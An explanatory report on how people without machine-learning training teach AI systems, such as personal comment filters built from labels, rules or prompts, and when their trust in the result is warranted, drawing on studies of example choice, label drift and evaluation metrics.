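# Teachable AI systems: when people without machine-learning training can trust what they have taught a machine

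## What it means to teach a machine and to trust the result

A teachable AI system is one whose behaviour a person can change by instructing it. The person might mark examples as right or wrong, write a rule, describe in ordinary language what they want, reward good behaviour or correct a mistake. Specialists used to do nearly all of this work. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual arrangement, in which machine-learning practitioners collect the data, choose an algorithm and tune it, while the people who know the subject mostly supply data and comment on results between rounds. In a teachable system, those people do the instructing themselves. In this report, the person who instructs is the teacher and the system is the learner.

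*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that their videos on gun control had gone viral, and to build filters that removed the comments they didn't want. No ready-made filter could have suited them all, because for half of the comments, at most 75% of the people who judged a comment agreed on whether to remove it. So only the person teaching a filter can say whether it is right. But the three real videos used in the study had drawn more than 5,000 comments, and people build filters to avoid reading everything. At some point the teacher stops checking and trusts the filter, and that trust may or may not match how reliably the filter does what it was taught.

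### Interactive machine learning and machine teaching

Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced that term to research on human-computer interaction. They proposed that users should train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes), look at its output immediately and correct it. To teach their tool, Crayons, to find skin in a picture, the user painted over a little skin and a little background. Crayons then built a classifier and showed how it classified the whole image. In their example, the first classifier mistook too much of a hand for background. The user painted over the errors, and the next classifier found most of the hand but also mistook some background for skin. One more round of painting produced a usable result. A feature is a property of a case that the learner uses to classify it, such as whether a comment contains a particular word. Crayons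 had more than 150 features to choose from for each pixel, and the user did not need to know about any of them.

Faster training made interactive machine learning possible. Older methods could take days to train without much inconvenience, but a person correcting a picture will not wait that long. Amershi and colleagues therefore define interactive machine learning by its updates, which are rapid (they immediately follow the user's input), focused (they change one aspect of the model) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). In course slides also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Knox adds that the person must observe the result of learning and deliberately provide input as a teacher. This definition would exclude a shop that silently logs purchases but include a film service whose users rate films to get better suggestions.

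"Machine teaching" is a more confusing term, because two groups of researchers use it for different things. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the study of how to make people more productive at building models. In that paper, a teacher is anyone who transfers knowledge of a concept to a learning machine, and a concept is a mapping from any example to a label, such as "remove" or "keep". Besides labeling examples, the teacher can pick revealing ones, propose features, state how labels relate to one another, or break a hard concept into easier ones. *Interactive machine teaching* (Ramos, Meek and colleagues) develops the same idea for people who are not machine-learning experts. In a related study, *Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, Ramos, Ng and colleagues (2020) had people play the learner instead of using software, and provided office materials,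 so that no interface would limit what teachers could express. The teachers gave their learners more than labels and considered more than predictions when judging them.

The other meaning is mathematical. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, assume a teacher who already knows the target exactly and ask for the best set of examples to get it across. Take a line from 0 to 1 with a hidden threshold, where everything above the threshold is positive. A learner that receives *n* random labelled points can locate the threshold to within roughly 1/*n*, so an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever the precision required. In general form, the teacher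 chooses a training set *D* to solve

minimise TeachingRisk(*m*) + η · TeachingCost(*D*), where *m* = MachineLearning(*D*).

Here *m* is the model that the learner produces from *D*, TeachingRisk measures how far *m* falls short of what the teacher wanted, and η sets the penalty for a longer lesson.

The teacher has to know how the learner turns data into a model. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants to convey a straight line through the origin with slope *s*, and who provides one point on that line, (*x*, *sx*). A learner using ordinary least squares recovers the slope. A learner using ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero with strength λ, gets the slope wrong from the same point. To teach the ridge learner the correct slope with one point, the teacher has to place that point off the line, at height *sx* + λ*s*/*x*.

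The owner of a comment filter has no formula for what the filter should learn and does not know how its algorithm works. Lay teaching is therefore machine teaching in Simard's sense, and the mathematics shows how well it could go at best. It also shows that correct examples do not guarantee that the machine learns the right thing.

### Once round the teaching loop

Wang and colleagues divide interactive teaching into repeating phases, which form the teaching loop. The teacher examines the learner's output on some cases, gives feedback, then assesses overall performance and decides whether to stop. One of their participants had written an instruction to remove comments with harmful descriptions. While looking through the results, the participant found that the filter had removed the comment "Jessica is the best" and guessed that it had taken that description for a harmful one. A teacher in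 this position can reword the instruction or add the comment as an example to keep, then run the filter again and look at what has changed.

The guess is part of the teacher's mental model, the idea of how the learner decides that the teacher uses to predict what it will do next. Nothing in the teaching loop ensures that this model is accurate. Wang and colleagues examined their participants' mental models in two ways. They asked participants how far they agreed that they understood their classifier, and had them explain one comment that the filter had wrongly removed and one that it had missed. The first measures a feeling of understanding, which a teacher can have while explaining the mistakes badly. The form of the interaction also affects mental models. In a robot-teaching experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, the robot constantly asked its teachers questions. Their mental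 models got worse, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

Repeating the loop also changes what the teacher wants. Simard and colleagues describe someone teaching a classifier to recognise web pages about gardening, who labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening and later decides that they do not belong. The early labels are now wrong, though they reflected the teacher's view at the time. Similarly, a person filtering comments may start by removing every insult and decide, forty comments later, that mild ones are tolerable.

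### Three kinds of learner

The effect of feedback depends on the type of system that receives it. The oldest type is a classifier retrained on the teacher's labels. In Wang and colleagues' version, one component converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple statistical method used the labelled comments to estimate the probability that the teacher would want each other comment removed. The system then prompted the teacher to label the comments with estimates closest to 0.5, which were the least certain. A new label shifts the estimates for many comments at once, and the teacher cannot directly control which ones.

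An agent trained on feedback learns actions through reinforcement learning. It acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When a person supplies the number, it serves as praise or blame. Amershi and colleagues describe people using this method to teach a simulated frog to find its way to water. The reward indicates how good the behaviour was, but not what the agent should have done instead.

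Teaching a large language model usually doesn't change the model's internal settings. Instead, the software sends the teacher's words along with each request. The prompt-based filter in the study by Wang and colleagues joined the teacher's description to a fixed instruction and sent it to the model with ten comments at a time. Some assistants also save short notes from earlier sessions and insert them into later requests. One sentence in a prompt can convey a wish that would take dozens of labels to express, but the model may interpret the words differently than the teacher intended. One participant complained that the model treated things as extreme that they would not have called extreme.

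A teacher who objects that the system should have kept a comment may be adding a data point, lowering a reward or adding a line of text. The same objection can have quite different effects on later comments depending on which of these it does.

### Counting the mistakes

To find out how well a machine has learned, its teacher needs to test it on cases that played no part in the teaching, which is called a held-out test. Google's *Datasets*, a page of its machine-learning course, recommends this as stronger proof of a model's fitness than testing on the training examples. A filter that merely memorised the comments its teacher had labelled would make no mistakes on those comments but might be worthless on new ones. Wang and colleagues had each participant label 100 comments before building anything, and kept these back for scoring. On average, participants wanted 35 removed and 65 kept. The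 counts below are invented to show how a filter might do on that average test.

| | Teacher wants it removed | Teacher wants it kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes it | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Filter keeps it | 11 | 59 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here (24 + 59)/100, or 83%. Precision is the share of removed comments that were unwanted, here 24/30, or 80%. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught, here 24/35, or about 69%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.74 here. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two when they differ widely.

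Accuracy is the most familiar of these figures and the easiest to misread. A filter that removed nothing would score 65% on this test. In a more extreme example from the same Google course, only 1% of cases belong to the class of interest, so a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. Accuracy also hides differences that a teacher would notice at once. A second filter might remove 42 comments, 30 of them rightly. It would also be 83% accurate, but with 86% recall and 71% precision. It would suit someone who worries more about seeing threats than about losing a friend's remark. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, accuracy did not differ significantly between labels, rules and prompts, though recall did.

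All of these numbers depend on the mix of comments as well as on the filter. Wang and colleagues assembled their comments so that an automatic toxicity score marked nearly half of them as toxic, and an ordinary feed may be far less toxic. Suppose that only 5% of the comments in the real feed are unwanted and that the filter in the table makes mistakes at the same rates. Out of 1,000 comments, it would remove about 34 of the 50 unwanted ones and about 88 of the 950 that the teacher wanted to keep. Precision would fall from 80% to 28% even though the filter had not changed.

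### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

The standard account of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots and industrial control done many years before language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the filter on and not checking what it removes. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A teacher who seriously doubts the filter may keep it running because there is no time to read the comments, and another who trusts it may not use it if setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

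Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability, which leads to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it, which leads to disuse. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

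One overall level of trust is too coarse for most taught systems. A filter may catch slurs dependably but miss sarcastic abuse, and a well-calibrated teacher would trust it only with the slurs. For this reason, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that any discussion of trust should specify what the system is trusted to do, which it calls the contract. The paper defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, so that making the system worse at its job could, at least in principle, reduce the trust. Trust that comes from a handsome interface is unwarranted, because the interface would look just as good on a broken filter. It is still unwarranted if the filter happens to work and the level of trust is right by luck. In practice, a teacher's warranted trust rests on evidence that the system will do what they taught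 it in the cases where they will use it.

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A held-out test gives evidence of performance, and an accurate mental model of the system gives evidence of process. A teacher whose mental model is vague or mistaken is poorly placed to judge cases the test did not include.

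### Three conditions for warranted trust

A teacher's trust in a machine is warranted only if the teacher conveys what they want, the machine applies it to new cases, and the teacher can tell whether it does.

Conveying what you want to a machine is hard because people often recognise what they want without being able to state it. Simard and colleagues argue that teachers do not know the programs running in their own heads; if they did, they could write them down and would not need machine learning. The means of expression can also limit what people convey. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues had a clear criterion, to remove calls for violence, but found no comments among the examples to demonstrate it with.

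Even when a teacher conveys clearly what they want, the filter may not apply it correctly to new comments. Another participant worried that if all the labelled comments mentioned Texas, the filter might learn to pick out the word "Texas". The word would then be a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in the teaching examples without being a reason for it. The filter could match its teacher's labels on all of those examples and still miss a threat about Ohio.

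Everyday use shows the teacher only one of the two kinds of mistake a comment filter can make. Unwanted comments that the filter misses appear in the feed, but the teacher won't see the welcome comments it removes without checking the removals. A teacher who never checks can mistake a filter with poor precision for a good one indefinitely.

A held-out test corrects that imbalance, but it gives a single score for conveying and carrying over. If the filter catches 24 of 35 unwanted comments, the teacher cannot tell from the score alone whether the description of the other 11 was bad or the learner generalised badly from a good one. The teacher needs to know which, because rewording an instruction will do little to fix a filter that relies on the wrong feature.

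## How non-experts choose and label examples

Someone who teaches a filter by labelling comments only has to recognise the unwanted ones, not explain what is wrong with them. They still have to choose which comments to label, and a poor choice can produce a bad filter even if every label is right. Computer scientists have worked out how few examples a perfect teacher would need, which gives a standard to compare real teachers with.

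### The shortest possible lesson

A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that agrees with that concept and with no other concept the learner could learn. The concept's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* calls this the most popular measure of how teachable a concept is and credits it to Goldman and Kearns (1995). The teaching dimension of a set of concepts is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it.

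Suppose every comment had a harshness score between 0 and 1, and a teacher wanted to remove everything scoring 0.62 or more. As with the hidden threshold that Zhu and colleagues describe, two examples are enough. The teacher can convey the cut-off to within 0.01 by labelling a comment scoring 0.61 "keep" and one scoring 0.63 "remove". With a finite list of comments, the lesson is exact because the labels of the comments just below and just above the cut-off determine all the others, so the teaching dimension is 2.

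In active learning, the learner chooses the examples and the teacher only labels them. To find the teacher's cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1, the learner would first ask about a comment scoring 0.5. By halving the remaining range with each question, it would get within 0.01 of the cutoff in seven questions. It would need on the order of 100 if the comments were picked at random.

Real comments don't come with a harshness score, so active learning usually relies on the learner's uncertainty. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which the learner trains on the labels it has, evaluates itself, and requests labels for more cases, often the ones it is least certain about. The label-based filter that Wang and colleagues tested selected cases this way. The method reduces the number of labels needed, but it misses mistakes that the learner makes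 with confidence. If a filter gave sarcastic abuse a 2% chance of being unwanted, it would not request labels for it, so the teacher would have to notice the problem and supply an example.

The two-example lesson also depends on generous assumptions about the teacher, who knows the cut-off exactly and never mislabels an example, and about the learner, which considers only cut-offs on the harshness scale and never contradicts an example it has seen. In the classic theory, the learner also keeps every concept that agrees with the examples. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that modern learners instead choose a single concept by optimisation, and works out separate teaching dimensions for three common types.

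Two examples can be enough to teach a classifier, even when there are many features. Zhu and colleagues give the case of a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The teacher must choose two examples so that the wanted boundary crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle. If the examples are comments, nobody could find such a pair by reading them.

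### Starting with clear cases

*How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) tested whether people teach in the way the theory recommends. Each of 31 participants arranged cards showing photographs of everyday objects along a ruler, according to how easily a person could pick the object up with one hand. The participants marked each card "graspable" or "not graspable", then taught the idea to a humanoid robot by holding up cards, using as few as they felt necessary. The robot learned nothing and only followed movement with its gaze, so that every participant had the same experience.

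None of the 31 participants started with the two objects on either side of the dividing line between graspable and not graspable, which are the two a perfect teacher would have shown. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with another object. They used about eight cards on average. Fourteen showed clear examples of both classes and then worked inwards towards the dividing line, while another fourteen moved along the scale from one end. The other three, who showed only graspable objects, were all in a group that could describe the objects in ordinary language, and the researchers suspect that they felt they had already explained the rule.

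Starting with clear cases looks wasteful, but Khan and colleagues show that it makes sense if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. In their model each case has *d* features, all running from 0 to 1, and only the first determines the label, with a cut-off at ½. The learner looks at one feature at a time. It picks at random among all the cut-offs, on any feature, that agree with the examples so far. If the teacher shows one positive example at *a* on the relevant feature and one negative example at *b*, the learner's expected error is

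*R* = [(½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)],

where *c* is the total length of the ranges in which cut-offs on irrelevant features still agree with the examples. The error is smallest when

*a* = (√(*c*² + 2*c*) − *c* + 1) / 2 and *b* = 1 − *a*.

With no irrelevant features, *c* is 0 and both examples belong at the boundary, as in the classic theory. With ten features, *c* averages 3, and the best examples are at 0.94 and 0.06. Two examples close together leave only a narrow range of possible cut-offs on the relevant feature, so the learner will almost certainly pick an irrelevant feature instead. Examples far apart make the relevant feature a more likely choice. Later pairs gradually rule out the irrelevant features, and the best examples move inwards. With average values in the same formulas, the second pair belongs at about 0.82 and 0.18, and the third at about 0.70 and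 0.30.

A comment filter has far more than ten features. If a teacher starts with two borderline comments and only the unwanted one mentions Texas, the examples support filtering on "Texas" at least as well as filtering on hostility. A vicious threat and a friendly greeting would be a better start. However, Khan and colleagues worked out this explanation after seeing their results, and it accounts only for the fourteen people who worked inwards. The obvious test is whether people start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features, and they left that to later work.

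### Learning to choose better examples

A teacher might also learn what to show by watching how the learner responds. Göpfert and colleagues had 800 crowdworkers teach coloured maps to a computer, a simplified version of telling a household robot where each room is. Each map had three colours, and the participant could click on eight points. After every click, the computer redrew its estimate of the borders and showed what percentage of the map was correct. Each person taught twelve maps after a warm-up. The instructions gave no hint of how the computer learned.

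Half of the participants taught a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives every spot the colour of the closest clicked point. The other half taught a decision tree, which divides the map using if-then rules. Participants' points worked better than randomly chosen ones with both learners, but their advantage clearly grew with practice only with the nearest-neighbour learner. The researchers suggest this may be because the clicked points are essentially the nearest-neighbour model, but are less directly connected to a tree's rules. Seeing their earlier clicks also helped participants. With the nearest-neighbour learner, those who could see them beat random choice from the second map onwards, while those who could not did so only from the seventh.

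These teachers had unusually good feedback because they could see the true map and their score covered all 4,096 pixels of it. The owner of a comment filter, by contrast, sees only the comments they happen to read. The learners were also about as simple as possible. The researchers had tried more complex ones, but those needed many more points before the teaching felt interactive.

### How much people vary their examples

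Outside the laboratory, a teacher's examples also have to cover the conditions in which the system will be used. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, asked 100 crowdworkers to teach a phone to tell apart three similar objects, such as three jars of spice. About half of them had never heard of machine learning or didn't know what it did. Each person took 30 photographs of each object, tested the resulting recogniser on 15 new photographs, then trained it again from scratch and retested it. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised a bonus for a robust one.

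Of the 100 participants, 77 varied their first training photographs in some way. They changed the object's size in the frame (65 people), the viewpoint (63), the location (39) or the lighting (19), and only 11 people varied all four. People easily recognise objects despite such changes. The remaining 23 participants varied nothing, and five of them said they wanted the pictures to be consistent.

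Another 47 participants varied the photographs of some objects but not others, which can introduce a spurious feature. If every picture of the cumin shows the same kitchen counter while the curry appears in several places, the recogniser may learn to identify cumin by the counter. One participant suspected a similar mistake, that the recogniser had confused the black stove behind the curry with the black cap of the cumin jar.

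Other participants misjudged what the recogniser could do. Nearly everyone sensibly photographed the objects' labels, which are distinctive, but many who mentioned the labels assumed the recogniser would read the words. Four people photographed both a container and its contents, such as cinnamon powder, although the two look nothing alike.

The participants tested less widely than they taught. Thirty did not vary their test photographs. Only 21 changed the location, and only six changed the lighting. Nobody tested with the opened packages or loose contents that some had used in training. So most of the recognisers were never tested on the difficult cases that would have shown whether they worked anywhere, anytime. Unsurprisingly, 22 participants had no changes to suggest when asked what they would do differently. Their recognisers had an average F1 score of 0.98 on the easy tests they had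 set.

Another 22 said they would vary their examples more, and 13 of them introduced a new kind of variation on the second try. Across the whole group, however, the only significant change was that fewer people varied the background. The average F1 score was 0.746 on the first try and 0.749 on the second.

Those scores come from each person's own test photographs, so they can't show whether the recognisers became more robust. The researchers recorded whether someone varied a feature such as the angle, but not by how much, so a participant who varied it more the second time would count as unchanged. The participants also may not have cared much about the result, since recognisers like this are usually meant for blind people and no participant reported a visual impairment.

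Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, had people test each other's classifiers. Fourteen children aged 7 to 13 taught Google's Teachable Machine, a web tool that learns to classify what a webcam sees, to recognise origami shapes. They gave it 61 images per class on average, and 51 of their 63 classifiers had roughly equal numbers of images in each class. When something went wrong with a class, they usually deleted its images and started again. Only four children ever added images to an existing class instead. Three children kept training until the tool's confidence score reached 100%.

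The children then swapped, and classifiers that had worked for their owners failed. Some had learned the owner's face along with the origami and did not work with anyone else's. One boy had worn a blue coat while teaching the tool to recognise a blue paper ghost, and the predictions depended on the coat. Another boy got rid of faces and backgrounds by covering the camera with a sticker, which worked but left him with a colour detector instead of an origami recogniser. Swapping exposed gaps in the children's examples, but adults sat with them, asked questions and pointed things out, including the blue coat, so it is hard to know how much the children would have noticed alone.

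A label applies to the whole picture, not only the object being taught, so a model can learn from the wrong part. Zhou (2022), in *Exploiting and Guiding User Interaction in Interactive Machine Teaching*, calls this problem teaching ambiguity. In one of Zhou's examples, a model correctly identified a cup with about 70% confidence but relied on the masked face of the person holding it. Zhou built a system called LookHere that detects when the teacher holds or points at an object and marks that part of the image as the thing to learn.

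Twelve people without an AI background tried this way of teaching. It took them 104 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for simply showing the objects and about 20 minutes or more for marking them by hand. The resulting models gave the right answer about as often as those from simple showing (82% and 85%). But the score for picking out the right object in the image rose from 0.14 to 0.61, an improvement that a teacher who counted only right answers would have missed.

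### Labels that drift

When a category depends on judgement, as "unwanted comment" does, a teacher's idea of it can change while they are labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution and point out that the resulting labels can contradict each other and mislead the learner. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), people labelled the same pieces of text more than once, across four language tasks, and their answers were inconsistent about a quarter of the time.

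Inconsistency does the most damage to the most efficient lessons. If the teacher's cut-off moves from 0.62 to 0.70, only the comments between those scores change labels, but comments near the cut-off are the ones a perfect teacher would show and an uncertain learner would ask about. A learner that halves the range with each question also cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the teacher mistakenly answers "remove" to the first question, about a comment scoring 0.5. The learner rules out every cut-off above 0.5, so even if all the later answers are right, it ends up 0.12 below the correct cut-off of 0.62. If it had learned from a hundred random examples instead, several others would have contradicted the mistake.

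Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling, in which people group similar items as they label them. The groups keep earlier decisions visible and make them easier to revise. Someone teaching a comment filter could group mild insults together and, if they later decided to allow them, change the whole group at once instead of finding each old label. In the experiments, people labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling.

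People who share a filter, such as the moderators of a forum, may also start with different concepts of what it should catch. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) observe in *Revolt* that incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently, and that screening out careless workers doesn't solve this.

### Does guidance help?

In principle, the learner could help the teacher choose examples. Zhu and colleagues point out that even without information about what the teacher wants, it can illustrate what a good lesson looks like. For instance, it could show that a cut-off of 0.3 can be taught with a negative case at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. A comment filter might similarly prompt the teacher for the harshest comment they would keep and the mildest they would remove. By Khan and colleagues' reasoning, though, that would be a poor way to start, because the filter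 would not yet have been taught that harshness is what matters.

Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos (2019), in *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning*, based their advice for non-experts on how experts work. They watched six experienced machine teachers build a classifier for articles about film and television from a collection of 90,000 documents. The experts mostly began by searching for keywords to find positive examples, and several then drew random articles to find negative ones. Once they had a rough classifier, they labelled the articles it was least certain about. When it separated the two classes well, they looked for mistakes by switching between different ways of finding articles. All six considered it important to test the classifier on unseen articles, but only one did so in the 35 minutes available.

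Wall and colleagues turned these habits into on-screen prompts, such as a suggestion to find and label ten positive examples by keyword. They gave 24 novices 45 minutes to build a classifier for articles about travel. A researcher behind the scenes sent the prompts to some of the novices, following fixed rules. The median F1 score was 0.240 with prompts and 0.224 without, which was not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.34). Three experts who did the same task had a median of 0.294. The paper's abstract reports that guided novices found the task less effortful and less mentally demanding, but those differences were not significant either.

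With only 24 novices, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the prompts. Even the unguided novices had some instruction, since everyone watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz. The teachers also supplied lists of keywords for the classifier to use as features, and Wall and colleagues concluded that a model was only as good as the knowledge put into it, whatever the order of the steps. A more basic reason for the result may therefore be that the prompts guided novices on what kind of example to look for next but could not supply that knowledge.

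Help seems to work better when it shows teachers something they would otherwise miss. The record of earlier clicks did this for Göpfert and colleagues' participants, and swapping did it for the children. Park and colleagues (2024) found something similar with DynamicLabels, a tool that shows users how a crowd would label their data. It helped 16 people spot conflicts and edge cases they could have overlooked, although they were machine-learning practitioners rather than novices.

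Zhou proposed in 2022 a live display that would show novices how varied their examples are. It would plot every image taught so far and the current camera view, so that the teacher could see whether another photograph would add anything. It would compare only the images, so it would not have to wait for the model to train. Such a display might have alerted the 23 people in Hong and colleagues' study whose photographs were all alike. But it could not distinguish differences that mattered from those that didn't, so it would count a photograph of the same jar next to a blue coat as new.

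## Teaching with written rules and prompts

By writing a rule or prompt, a teacher can state which differences between comments matter, which they can't do with labels alone. Someone who objects to threats but has nothing against Texas can write that down, either as a rule that software checks word by word or as a prompt that a language model interprets. The teacher usually gives the instruction once and expects the system to follow it from then on, so it has to work on comments that nobody has posted yet. The teacher also has to put into words something they may only recognise when they see it.

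### How a rule and a prompt reach a decision

In the rule-based filter that Wang and colleagues built, each rule has one or more "include" lists of phrases and, optionally, a list of exceptions. A comment matches a rule if it contains at least one phrase from every "include" list and no exception. The filter removes any comment that matches at least one rule. A teacher who wants to remove personal attacks on politicians might write a rule that combines a list containing "idiot", "clown" and "stupid" with a list containing "senator" and "governor". The rule would remove "The senator is a clown". It would miss "The senator has the backbone of a jellyfish", which contains none of the listed insults, and would wrongly remove "I felt stupid when the senator explained it", which attacks nobody.

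Longer lists help only with the first of these mistakes. The software could suggest similar phrases and catch altered spellings, but no list can specify that the insult has to be aimed at the senator. One participant had this problem with attacks on organisations. They listed attacks and organisations separately, then found that requiring a phrase from each list did not capture the relationship between the two.

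With a prompt, the teacher writes "remove personal attacks" and a language model applies those words to each comment. It can recognise the jellyfish remark as an attack even though nobody listed it. But the teacher has not said whether attacks on public figures, attacks on whole groups, or insults quoted by someone objecting to them should count. The outcome in these cases depends on how the model interprets "attack", and the teacher can learn that interpretation only by looking at the results.

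A teacher can work out what a rule will do with any comment by looking for the rule's words in it, but can't foresee every way people will phrase an attack. With a prompt, the teacher can only guess at the decision, even with the comment in front of them. One of Wang and colleagues' participants preferred rules for this reason, but acknowledged that prompts were better at catching things.

### Fifteen minutes with each method

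Each of the 37 participants built three filters, one from labels, one from rules and one from prompts, in random order. They had 15 minutes for each, not counting time spent waiting for the computer. The researchers saved each filter every 30 seconds and scored it on the 100 comments the participant had labelled beforehand. The table gives the average differences between the finished filters, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

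| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts had the highest F1 scores because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Their recall was 0.232 higher than that of rules, so with about 35 unwanted comments in each test, they caught about eight more. Since accuracy was practically the same, prompts must also have wrongly removed about eight more of the 65 comments that the participant wanted to keep. The F1 score can still rise because it doesn't count comments that a filter correctly keeps.

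At the same rates, in a calmer feed with only 50 unwanted comments in 1,000, prompts would catch about 12 more unwanted comments than rules but would also remove nearly 120 more welcome ones. The rates might well be better there, since ordinary comments are probably easier to judge than those in a heated argument about gun control. Still, a teacher who cares about losing welcome comments can't conclude from the F1 scores that prompts are the best choice.

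Prompts also worked quickly, reaching on average 95% of their peak F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their peak recall within seven. After that they improved little, and participants made fewer and fewer changes to them. Rules kept improving, so prompts' lead in F1 shrank from 0.155 after five minutes to 0.133 after ten and 0.105 at the end. The experiment ended too early to show whether rules would have caught up.

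Precision stalled with both methods, and sometimes fell. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of making existing ones more specific, which they often found harder. In the rule-based filter, a new rule may catch more unwanted comments, but it can't restore a welcome one that another rule has removed.

The participants were university students, mostly undergraduates, and all the comments were in English and came from three videos on one political topic. Participants had read their test comments before building their filters, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the filters. This would have affected all three methods, so it is a bigger problem for the scores than for the comparison between methods.

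### When people preferred each method

Despite the difference in F1, participants did not significantly prefer any of the three methods overall. Their choice depended largely on how clearly they knew what they wanted. Those who wanted something clear and general, such as removing hate speech, found prompts easiest. One explained that a rule might need a thousand words, while with a prompt they could think of ten and let the model infer the rest.

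Rules suited people who wanted to avoid a particular topic. One participant would have written rules with a short list of relevant words after a distressing event such as a bombing. A prompt on the same subject might also remove comments on similar topics.

Labelling was easiest for people who had an intuition about what they wanted but could not define it. Participants found it significantly less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other methods, and they tended to trust the algorithm to infer what they wanted more than they trusted themselves to explain it. The test scores did not support that trust, since filters built from labels had lower precision than those built from rules and lower recall than those built from prompts. People who already knew what they wanted disliked labelling, and one asked why they had to make hundreds of small decisions just to state a preference.

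Participants also differed over which mistakes they would accept. One was afraid of ending up in an echo chamber and wanted to know what even "really crazy people" were saying. Another didn't mind losing some harmless posts, because there would always be more. The effort of building the filter mattered too, especially to people who did not want to read abuse while building it. Participants looked at 53 comments on average when writing prompts, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels.

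### Faults that people could find but not fix

When a filter built from labels made a mistake, participants could not tell which labels had caused it. The rule-based filter, by contrast, showed which phrase had triggered a removal, and the prompt-based filter showed which of the participant's prompts had done so. The researchers did not ask the model to explain its decisions, because earlier studies had found that such explanations could be inaccurate.

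Knowing which phrase caused a mistake helped participants when they could fix it by adding another phrase. If a rule missed "idiots" because its list contained only "idiot", they could add the plural. Knowing the phrase helped much less when the same word was harmless in one comment and abusive in another. Deleting "stupid" from the list would let through comments from people who said they felt stupid, but also comments that called someone else stupid.

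Participants who wrote prompts found that the language model interpreted their descriptions too broadly and had trouble with differences of degree, although its ability to take account of context should have given prompts an advantage. One participant could not get it to distinguish mild insults, such as calling someone a fool, from attacks that could do harm. Another struggled to separate threats from comments that merely used the words "shoot" or "kill", which are hard to avoid in a discussion of gun control. Participants could see which prompt was at fault, but many could not fix it because they could not describe the boundary between two kinds of comment.

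Many participants resorted to the other two methods within their prompts. Some wrote prompts that worked like rules, listing specific insults so that the model would catch different spellings but not generalise further. Others pasted in comments as examples, which amounts to labelling, and four people included more than five. Even examples were unreliable. One participant copied an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the filter still did not remove it.

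The filters ran on a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and models have improved a lot since. A current model would be much less likely to ignore an example the teacher had pasted in. Other failures had less to do with the model's ability. One participant wanted to remove irrelevant comments, but the software did not give the model the video the comments were supposed to be about. And even a very capable model cannot tell from the words "personal attacks" whether this particular teacher minds seeing someone called a fool.

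### What instructions leave out

An instruction is under-specified if it leaves open something that matters to the person who gave it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) points out that this is a minor problem for most chatbot users, who can keep asking until they get one satisfactory answer. It is much more serious for developers, whose prompts have to work in many situations. For instance, if the developer of a travel assistant forgets to require that it mention visas, some of its users might be refused entry to a country. Someone who writes a prompt for a comment filter faces the same problem as a developer, but usually lacks a developer's habit of testing.

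People leave out parts of an instruction even when they have all of it in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey fully specified instructions through a chat interface and passed on the whole instruction only 34% of the time. A teacher who is still working out what they want will presumably omit more.

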